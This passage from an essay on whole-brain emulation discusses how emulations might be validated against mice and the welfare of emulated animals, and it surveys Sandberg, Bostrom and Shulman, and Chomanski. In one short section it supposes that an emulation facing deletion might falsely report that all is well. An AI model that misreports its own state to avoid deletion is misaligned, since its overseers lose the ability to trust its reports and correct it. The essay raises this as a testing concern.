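A defender could fairly object that rare, random lapses are just noise, which living brains have plenty of. A small bias in one direction would be more worrying. For example, an emulation might care slightly less about what others think. An emulated mouse with this fault would still huddle with its companions and sniff strangers. An emulated person might apologise a little less often and lose touch with a few friends, and would then have fewer people to care about. After several years they could be noticeably colder, without ever having done anything a tester would have marked as a failure.

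Linssen and Koene cite genetics as evidence that tiny effects can matter in combination. Studies of more than 200,000 people have linked intelligence to hundreds of genetic variants, each of which accounts for a tiny part of it. If an emulation's errors work the same way, no affordable number of mice would be enough to detect them one by one.

Testers can look inside an emulated mouse to find errors long before they affect its behaviour. They might find, for example, that the method makes one type of receptor 3 per cent too weak. But studying mice wouldn't show them what a 3 per cent error does to a person's patience or loyalty, or how large an error a person's character can tolerate.

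### A thousand times as many neurons

Independent errors may partly cancel out in a brain with 1,200 times as many neurons, but the extra size also gives rare faults far more chances to occur.

Suppose a method makes a particular serious mistake once in every 100 million neurons. A mouse brain has about 70 million, so a mouse emulation has a 50 per cent chance of containing no such mistake. A human emulation would contain about 860. Most might do no harm, but if this kind of mistake can set off a seizure, one in the wrong place could be enough. Testers would have to emulate about 1,200 mice, or about 140 marmosets, to try the method on as many neurons as one person has.

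Greater size alone doesn't necessarily cause new kinds of faults. If the human cortex consists mostly of more copies of circuits that mice also have, a method that can emulate those circuits should be able to emulate most of a human brain. But emulating mice can't show whether that is true of the circuits people use for language or moral reasoning.

### Why asking the emulation would not settle it

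Unlike a mouse, a human emulation could answer questions. Testers should ask it how it feels and what it cares about, but they should be careful about believing the answers.

A language model trained on a person's diary, emails and recorded conversations could probably satisfy their friends on most subjects the friends would think to raise, without any emulated brain. A builder could also mislead people unintentionally. Eon's virtual fly walked smoothly because a ready-made controller moved its legs, and a ready-made speech program could hide faults in a human emulation in the same way. It might turn garbled brain activity into fluent sentences, which listeners would credit to the emulated brain.

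Even if the words come from the emulated neurons, the emulation has to judge itself with the brain whose accuracy is in doubt. If its moods have become flatter, its memories of happier times may seem flatter too, so it might not notice the change. If its values have shifted, it will probably approve of the new ones, since people usually approve of the values they have. An emulation that expects to be deleted if it fails also has a good reason to claim that all is well.

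Testers could also wrongly reject a faithful copy. Linssen and Koene expect that leaving a biological body behind would itself change someone's personality, desires and goals. An emulation that says it feels like a different person may therefore be a faithful copy of someone reacting normally to an extraordinary event. Linssen and Koene suggest testing an emulation soon after it starts running, before it has had much time to change.

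A complaint is still stronger evidence than a reassurance. Suppose half of all emulations are faithful, and that 95 per cent of the faithful ones and 90 per cent of the unfaithful ones say they feel like themselves. If an emulation says this, the chance that it is faithful rises only from 50 to 51 per cent. If it says that something is wrong, the chance falls to 33 per cent. These numbers are invented, but a good emulation and a good imitation would both normally offer reassurance. If an emulation says it no longer feels anything for its children, testers should take that seriously.

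### Evidence that has to come from people

Before anyone volunteers for a scan, researchers can use living human tissue to test whether rules learned in mice hold for human neurons. They can also record how language areas behave in patients who already need brain surgery. Neither method would show whether a whole person's values survive emulation.

To test an emulation's values and self-reports, testers need evidence about the particular person, and much of it has to exist before the scan. They need to know how the person behaved when acting on their values required sacrifice, what they remembered that the emulation's builders could not have read about, and what their ordinary moods were like. They also need the person's own view of what would count as surviving, because after the scan they can ask only the emulation.

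Testers would then need evidence from the running emulation that its speech depends on the emulated brain, that it still acts on the same values when it has to give something up to do so, and that its moods and attachments last for months or years. They would need this evidence from varied volunteers, because testing only eager, healthy people could make emulation look better than it is. This happened with the drug rimonabant, whose trials left out people with a history of depression.

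Nobody can gather this second kind of evidence until a person has been emulated, so the first volunteer would have to decide without it.

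## Welfare objections to emulating animals

A mouse programme would certainly harm living mice and might harm emulated ones. Before the scan, a surgeon would implant electrodes in the source mouse's brain. Testers would then limit its water so that it would work for a drink, puff air at its eye, keep it awake and give it drugs. A technician would then kill it and preserve its brain. According to The Hastings Center's *Consider the Mouse*, mice and people have much the same nerve pathways for pain, which is why scientists use mice to study it. Builders might scan only one or two mice, but they would set the model's parameters using experiments on many others, and one recording project used 139.

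It is uncertain whether an emulated mouse would feel anything, but if it did, mistakes in building it could leave it worse off than the mouse it was copied from. In a living mouse, a build-up of carbon dioxide triggers an urge to breathe. If a builder left the lungs out of the virtual body and sent the brainstem the wrong carbon dioxide signal, the emulation might feel as if it were suffocating for as long as it ran.

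Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who compared the first conscious machines to infants deliberately engineered to have cognitive and emotional deficits. The machines would experience their deficits and have no representative on any ethics committee. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, reports that Metzinger wants an outright ban on research into artificial consciousness.

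The greater welfare concern is probably an emulation that is accurate enough to feel but still has faults that make it suffer. Builders would produce more of these as their methods improved. A cruder emulation, whose network falls silent or has constant seizures, is unlikely to feel much.

### Treating an emulated mouse as a mouse

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) argued that the moral status of emulated animals is uncertain and proposed a principle for dealing with the uncertainty. An emulated mouse should have a mouse's feelings if feelings depend only on the brain's causal structure, but nobody can yet show that they do.

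A draft of the paper urged caution about either attributing suffering to software or denying it, since we don't know what suffering is or which part of it matters morally. In *Ethics of brain emulation*, a discussion of the draft on the forum LessWrong, one commenter refused to take the draft seriously because it never defined suffering. Another replied that everyone who has suffered knows what it is, and that science can't yet offer anything better. A definition would be useful only if it specified which physical processes to look for.

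Sandberg's principle is to assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original, and to treat it accordingly. Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* quotes him as adding "absent countervailing evidence". When asked what would count as such evidence, Sandberg said the simplest case would be electrical activity unlike the real animal's. Activity resembling an epileptic seizure would also suggest that the emulation was not conscious, although he found that case more worrying.

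By this standard, Eon's virtual fly gives little cause for concern, because its neurons fire only when stimulated. An emulated mouse that passed tests of neural activity, sleep and memory would offer much less evidence against consciousness.

Sandberg also makes an argument that doesn't depend on whether emulations feel. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes his paper as saying that if pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, "the same cruel impulse is present" in pinching an emulated one's. This resembles Kant's view that kicking a dog is wrong because of what it shows about the person who does it. But the argument hardly applies to a program that runs tests automatically, since nobody need have a cruel impulse.

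The principle implies that if testers would give a living mouse a painkiller, they should give its emulation a virtual one, which could block the relevant signals without side effects. They should also give the emulation an environment that isn't too monotonous.

Deleting an emulated animal is harder to judge. Sandberg says death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and because it permanently ends an individual's experience and identity. An emulation restored from a backup loses only its experiences since the backup, which he calls a partial death. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* asks whether an emulated animal has died if identical copies remain, and whether repeatedly deleting copies would show it too little respect.

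Sandberg worries that flawed human emulations might become "patients" whom nobody could cure or would be allowed to switch off. The principle of treating an emulation like the original animal creates no such problem for mice, since laboratories routinely kill mice after experiments. Its weakness is that if people treat laboratory mice badly, it lets them treat emulated mice just as badly.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) say that digital minds comparable to certain animals should have the protections those animals ought to have, even if the animals don't have them now. They offer this and their other propositions tentatively, without fully endorsing them.

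### Doubts about software and insects

Some philosophers deny that an emulation on an ordinary computer could feel anything. Chomanski describes an argument by Eric Mandelbaum that consciousness might depend on the brain's particular hardware, perhaps on the way neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms. A computer can calculate the results of those conversions without carrying them out. If Mandelbaum is right, a mouse emulation could pass every behavioural test without feeling anything.

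Bostrom and Shulman reject this view. They hold that the right computational structure can produce consciousness in silicon as well as in living tissue. They also propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. The second claim doesn't settle the dispute with Mandelbaum, because he denies that the experiences would be the same.

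Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, argues in *Which Computations Do I Care About?* that digital minds deserve moral concern if they run the right algorithms. He imagines surgeons replacing your neurons one by one with chips that behave identically. You would wake up unable to tell whether you had neurons or chips, so he thinks both versions of you would deserve equal concern.

Tomasik later decided that this test was inadequate, partly because it leaves open how detailed a copy must be to count as you. Early animal emulations raise the same problem. An emulation with the right wiring but no peptides runs some of the mouse's algorithms and lacks others, and nobody knows which of them matter for suffering. Tomasik also thinks that deciding what counts as suffering is partly a choice about what to care about, so more experiments might not end the disagreement.

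Companies that promise customers survival through emulation can't easily use the sceptics' argument that software cannot feel. If that argument is right, an emulated person has no experiences either, and a customer who paid to go on living would be dead. To claim consistently that emulated mice feel nothing, a company would have to give up its promise or explain why emulated people would be different. A neuroscientist who wants an emulation only as a research tool can make the same claim without this problem.

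People who accept that software could feel may still doubt that flies do. An insect may keep walking on a crushed leg, or keep eating while a predator eats it, whereas an injured mouse guards its wound. However, insects that lack some responses to injury may still have other kinds of unpleasant experiences.

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch suggests a way to act without settling the question. He calls an animal a sentience candidate if the evidence makes its capacity for feeling a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and he counts insects as candidates. He argues that candidates deserve precautions in proportion to the risk, and that the public should help decide which precautions are proportionate. Birch also warns that AI systems can imitate signs of feeling because they learn from human writing. An emulation built from a wiring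 map would be less open to this suspicion, unless its builder had tuned it to behave as if it were in pain.

Bostrom (2018), in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, argues for precaution with a story about two pest exterminators who have sealed a building. One hears what might be knocking, the other says it could be the wind, and they decide to start fumigating because they aren't sure. This would be reckless, since they could check in a few minutes.

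The story supports easy, inexpensive precautions much more than it supports a ban, which might delay treatments for people and perhaps keep living mice in laboratories for longer. Precaution also needs some limit because, as Bostrom and Shulman note, many theories of consciousness, taken literally, imply that very simple software is slightly conscious. The case for precaution is stronger for an emulated mouse than for most software because the emulation copies the brain of an animal that almost certainly can suffer.

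### Eighty-two mouse-years

A builder may have to try many candidate emulations before finding a good one. If 1,000 mouse emulations each go through 30 simulated days of tests, they accumulate 30,000 days of possible experience, or about 82 years.

Bostrom and Shulman propose that running an emulation faster doesn't reduce how much it experiences. At 1,000 times normal speed, a simulated month would take 43 minutes but, in their view, would still feel like a month. They also propose that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience.

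Some people doubt that exact copies of a mind add to the amount of experience. Tomasik describes a thought experiment by Bostrom in which someone slides an insulator down the middle of a conscious computer's wires, splitting it into two identical computers. Many people feel that this wouldn't double the amount of experience. This doubt makes little difference to the 82 years, because the 1,000 candidates would differ from one another.

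Eighty-two years is roughly the combined lifespan of 33 mice, far fewer than the millions in laboratories. One LessWrong commenter thought it perverse to worry about animal research at all while people raise billions of animals for food. But an AI builder might try a million candidates, which would bring the total to 82,000 mouse-years.

Testing how much damage an emulation can tolerate would add about 115 mouse-years, more than the original search, if testers damaged each of 279 brain regions at five levels of severity, using a separate copy each time, and put every copy through the battery. All of these copies would have damaged brains.

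### Better evidence and greater risk

An emulated mouse provides better evidence about people if it includes more of what mice and people share. For example, testing whether a method distorts mood requires an emulation that can have moods. But if an emulated mouse can become anxious, some of the faulty emulations may be anxious all the time. An emulated marmoset would provide better evidence than a mouse, but it might also suffer in more ways.

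More testing also creates a conflict, but the conflict is milder for held-out tests because they are run only on emulations that the builder has finished and submitted. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a fault that appears in 2 per cent of situations, testers need to try about 149 situations. At one situation a day, this would take 1.2 mouse-years for three submissions, compared with 408 mouse-years for all 1,000 candidates.

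Most of the possible suffering comes from the builder's search for a working method, so limits on that search would do the most good. Cutting back the final examination would prevent very little suffering and might allow a faulty method to be used on people. The examination could still be harsh, because some of the most informative held-out tests use hunger, drugs or brain damage.

Builders can reduce the conflict by settling as many questions as possible with emulated flies and isolated circuits before they emulate a whole mouse. But because few people object to emulating flies, this could encourage builders to run enormous numbers of them. The Psychologist reports a similar shift with living animals, in which neuroscientists in some countries used more pigs as protection for primates increased and researchers used fewer of them.

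### Replacing laboratory animals

Supporters of emulation can argue that it would eventually spare far more animals than it harmed. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), a summary of a talk by Sandberg, calls a perfect software copy "the ideal lab animal". Once a mouse emulation worked, scientists could copy it indefinitely instead of breeding and killing mice.

Sandberg acknowledges that researchers would have to use living mice first. According to Gizmodo, he said that they can't replace animal tests with simulations until the simulations are accurate, and that making them accurate will probably require animal tests. He doesn't want to stop the work because of this, but Inverse's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One* quotes him as saying, "We don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses."

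The defence also conflicts with Sandberg's own principle. An emulation that can replace a mouse in a study of chronic pain must reproduce whatever the pain does to the mouse's brain. If software can feel, such an emulation is probably in pain. An emulation whose brain activity differs enough from a mouse's to remove this worry would also be a poor substitute for the mouse. Replacement works better for studies of navigation or sleep, for example, where the emulation can be comfortable. Emulations would not help with most studies of the liver or the immune system, since these need more than a brain.

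Lower costs could also lead to many more experiments. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2021) lists quick, easy and exact copying among the basic features of software. Suppose a laboratory that used 50 living mice a year switches to 10,000 emulated ones in equally unpleasant experiments, and that an emulation, if it can feel, suffers as much as a mouse. The switch then reduces expected suffering only if the chance that emulations can feel is below 50 in 10,000, or 0.5 per cent. Few people could justify being that confident that emulations feel nothing.

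The defence of emulating animals is strongest if the emulations are treated better than the mice they replace. Scientists could pause them between experiments, block their pain completely and never keep them in a cramped cage. These benefits depend on how people choose to run the emulations.

### What animal-research law covers

Bostrom writes that in the United Kingdom, every project that experiments on living vertebrates or cephalopods, such as octopuses, needs a licence, as do the researchers and their institution. Each project application must weigh the expected benefits against the harms. EU Directive 2010/63 covers much the same animals, including larval fish once they can feed themselves. Neither law covers worms or flies, and an emulation is not a living vertebrate.

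According to Chomanski, the US Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice, the animals scientists use most often. A separate federal policy covers all living vertebrates in research funded by the US Public Health Service, but it does not apply to companies that use only private money.

In Britain or the European Union, a company would therefore need permission to implant electrodes in one mouse and kill it for scanning, but not to then run 1,000 faulty emulations of that mouse. Ars Technica suggests that the lack of rules will matter little for worms and insects, since even strict laboratories place few restrictions on experiments with invertebrates. The lack of rules would be much harder to ignore once someone emulated a mammal.

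For now, the protection of emulated animals depends on what companies choose to do. In 2023 Bostrom and Shulman thought it too early to call for government regulation, but recommended that the largest AI organisations make someone responsible for representing the interests of digital minds. An emulation company could appoint such a person before it emulates its first mouse. Eon does not appear to have published a welfare policy for emulated animals.

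### Who would protect an emulated mouse

Chomanski argues that even if builders could prevent needless suffering, emulations would still have a problem because they would be extremely vulnerable to others. A being is extremely vulnerable to another if it needs something to flourish that only the other can provide and is free to withhold. An emulated mouse would depend in this way on whoever controlled its computer. Anyone with access could erase it, copy it or alter its mind.

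To decide whether creating an emulated animal is wrong, Chomanski imagines stray kittens and puppies that will die before they can experience anything as good or bad. A genie offers to save them by placing them with families as pets. Accepting would be fine in a world where everyone reliably acted justly, and wrong in one where people enjoyed cruelty. In the real world, the answer depends on whether institutions can stop people from abusing their power, and Chomanski thinks the same is true of emulated animals.

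The comparison makes staged validation look better than it is. The strays would go to homes, whereas most candidate emulations would be tested for a few weeks and then deleted. Good institutions could prevent gratuitous cruelty, but validation would still deliberately include sleep loss, drugs and brain damage.

Review boards already examine research on people and animals, so they are the obvious institution to oversee animal emulation. Chomanski doubts that they would be enough. Some studies he cites are very critical of boards for human research, and according to others, there is no good way to measure how well boards work. He also cites scholars who think the authorities under-enforce the Animal Welfare Act. But the lack of a good measure doesn't show that boards fail, and a board could at least ask how many candidate emulations a builder intends to run and why fewer wouldn't be enough.

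Chomanski prefers competition where it is possible. Human emulations could earn money and pay competing agencies to protect them, switching if one did a poor job. An emulated mouse could not do this, so he suggests letting outsiders sue on its behalf and keep part of any damages. This would give people a reason to look for abuse, but they would also profit when it occurred, a problem he hopes other institutions, such as liability insurers, would limit.

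Outsiders can't see what happens inside a company's computers, so lawsuits would work only if builders had to keep tamper-proof records of every run and show them to inspectors. Chomanski's main objection to review boards, that selfish or ignorant people may run them, also applies to courts and insurers. Boards and lawsuits would probably work better together, because a board can prevent harm and the threat of a lawsuit gives builders a reason to obey the board.

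### Stopping rules, painkillers and stored copies

Scientists who use living animals are supposed to follow the "three Rs": replace animals where possible, reduce the number used, and refine procedures to cause less distress. Bostrom suggests that similar principles might guide research on digital creatures.

The simplest way to reduce mouse-years is to stop bad candidates early. Suppose a mediocre candidate has an 80 per cent chance of passing each day's tests and an excellent one has a 98 per cent chance.

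| When the builder stops a candidate | Mouse-years used by 1,000 mediocre candidates | Excellent candidates that complete all 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82 | 100% |
| At its second failure | 27 | 88% |
| At its first failure | 14 | 55% |

Stopping at the second failure avoids two thirds of the possible suffering and loses few good candidates. The builder should also stop any emulation that shows signs of distress, such as refusing virtual food or brain activity like an injured mouse's. At 1,000 times normal speed, a person who took a minute to react would leave the emulation in distress for almost 17 simulated hours, so software would have to monitor it. Even then, a faulty emulation might suffer without showing any of the usual signs.

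Sandberg also suggests leaving out the signals that correspond to pain. According to Ars Technica, anyone who knows enough to build a brain capable of suffering should also know how to bypass its pain centres, but a builder can copy a brain without understanding how it works. Cutting the input from the virtual body's pain sensors would be easier, but it would leave fear, thirst and loneliness, as well as pain that starts in the brain itself, such as the pain people feel in a limb they have lost.

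Testing an emulation without pain can't show whether the method reproduces pain correctly, which it would need to do for a person. Testers could partly get around this by giving the source mouse a painkiller during some of the tests before the scan, then comparing the results with those from an emulation whose pain signals were reduced to match. The builder would keep pain blocked while searching for a working emulation and restore it only for a few short, mild tests of the final candidate.

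Bostrom and Shulman also recommend storing the final state of the most advanced AI systems, so that people could later revive them and give them better lives. They think it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1 per cent of the budget on this, or $1 million for a $1 billion mouse project. If the whole mouse brain had as many synapses per cubic millimetre as the mapped piece of cortex, and each synapse took four bytes, one emulation would need about a terabyte. All 1,000 emulations would fit in a petabyte of storage, which should cost well under $1 million. If someone later found the fault that had made a stored mouse suffer, they could revive it, though this would not undo its earlier suffering.
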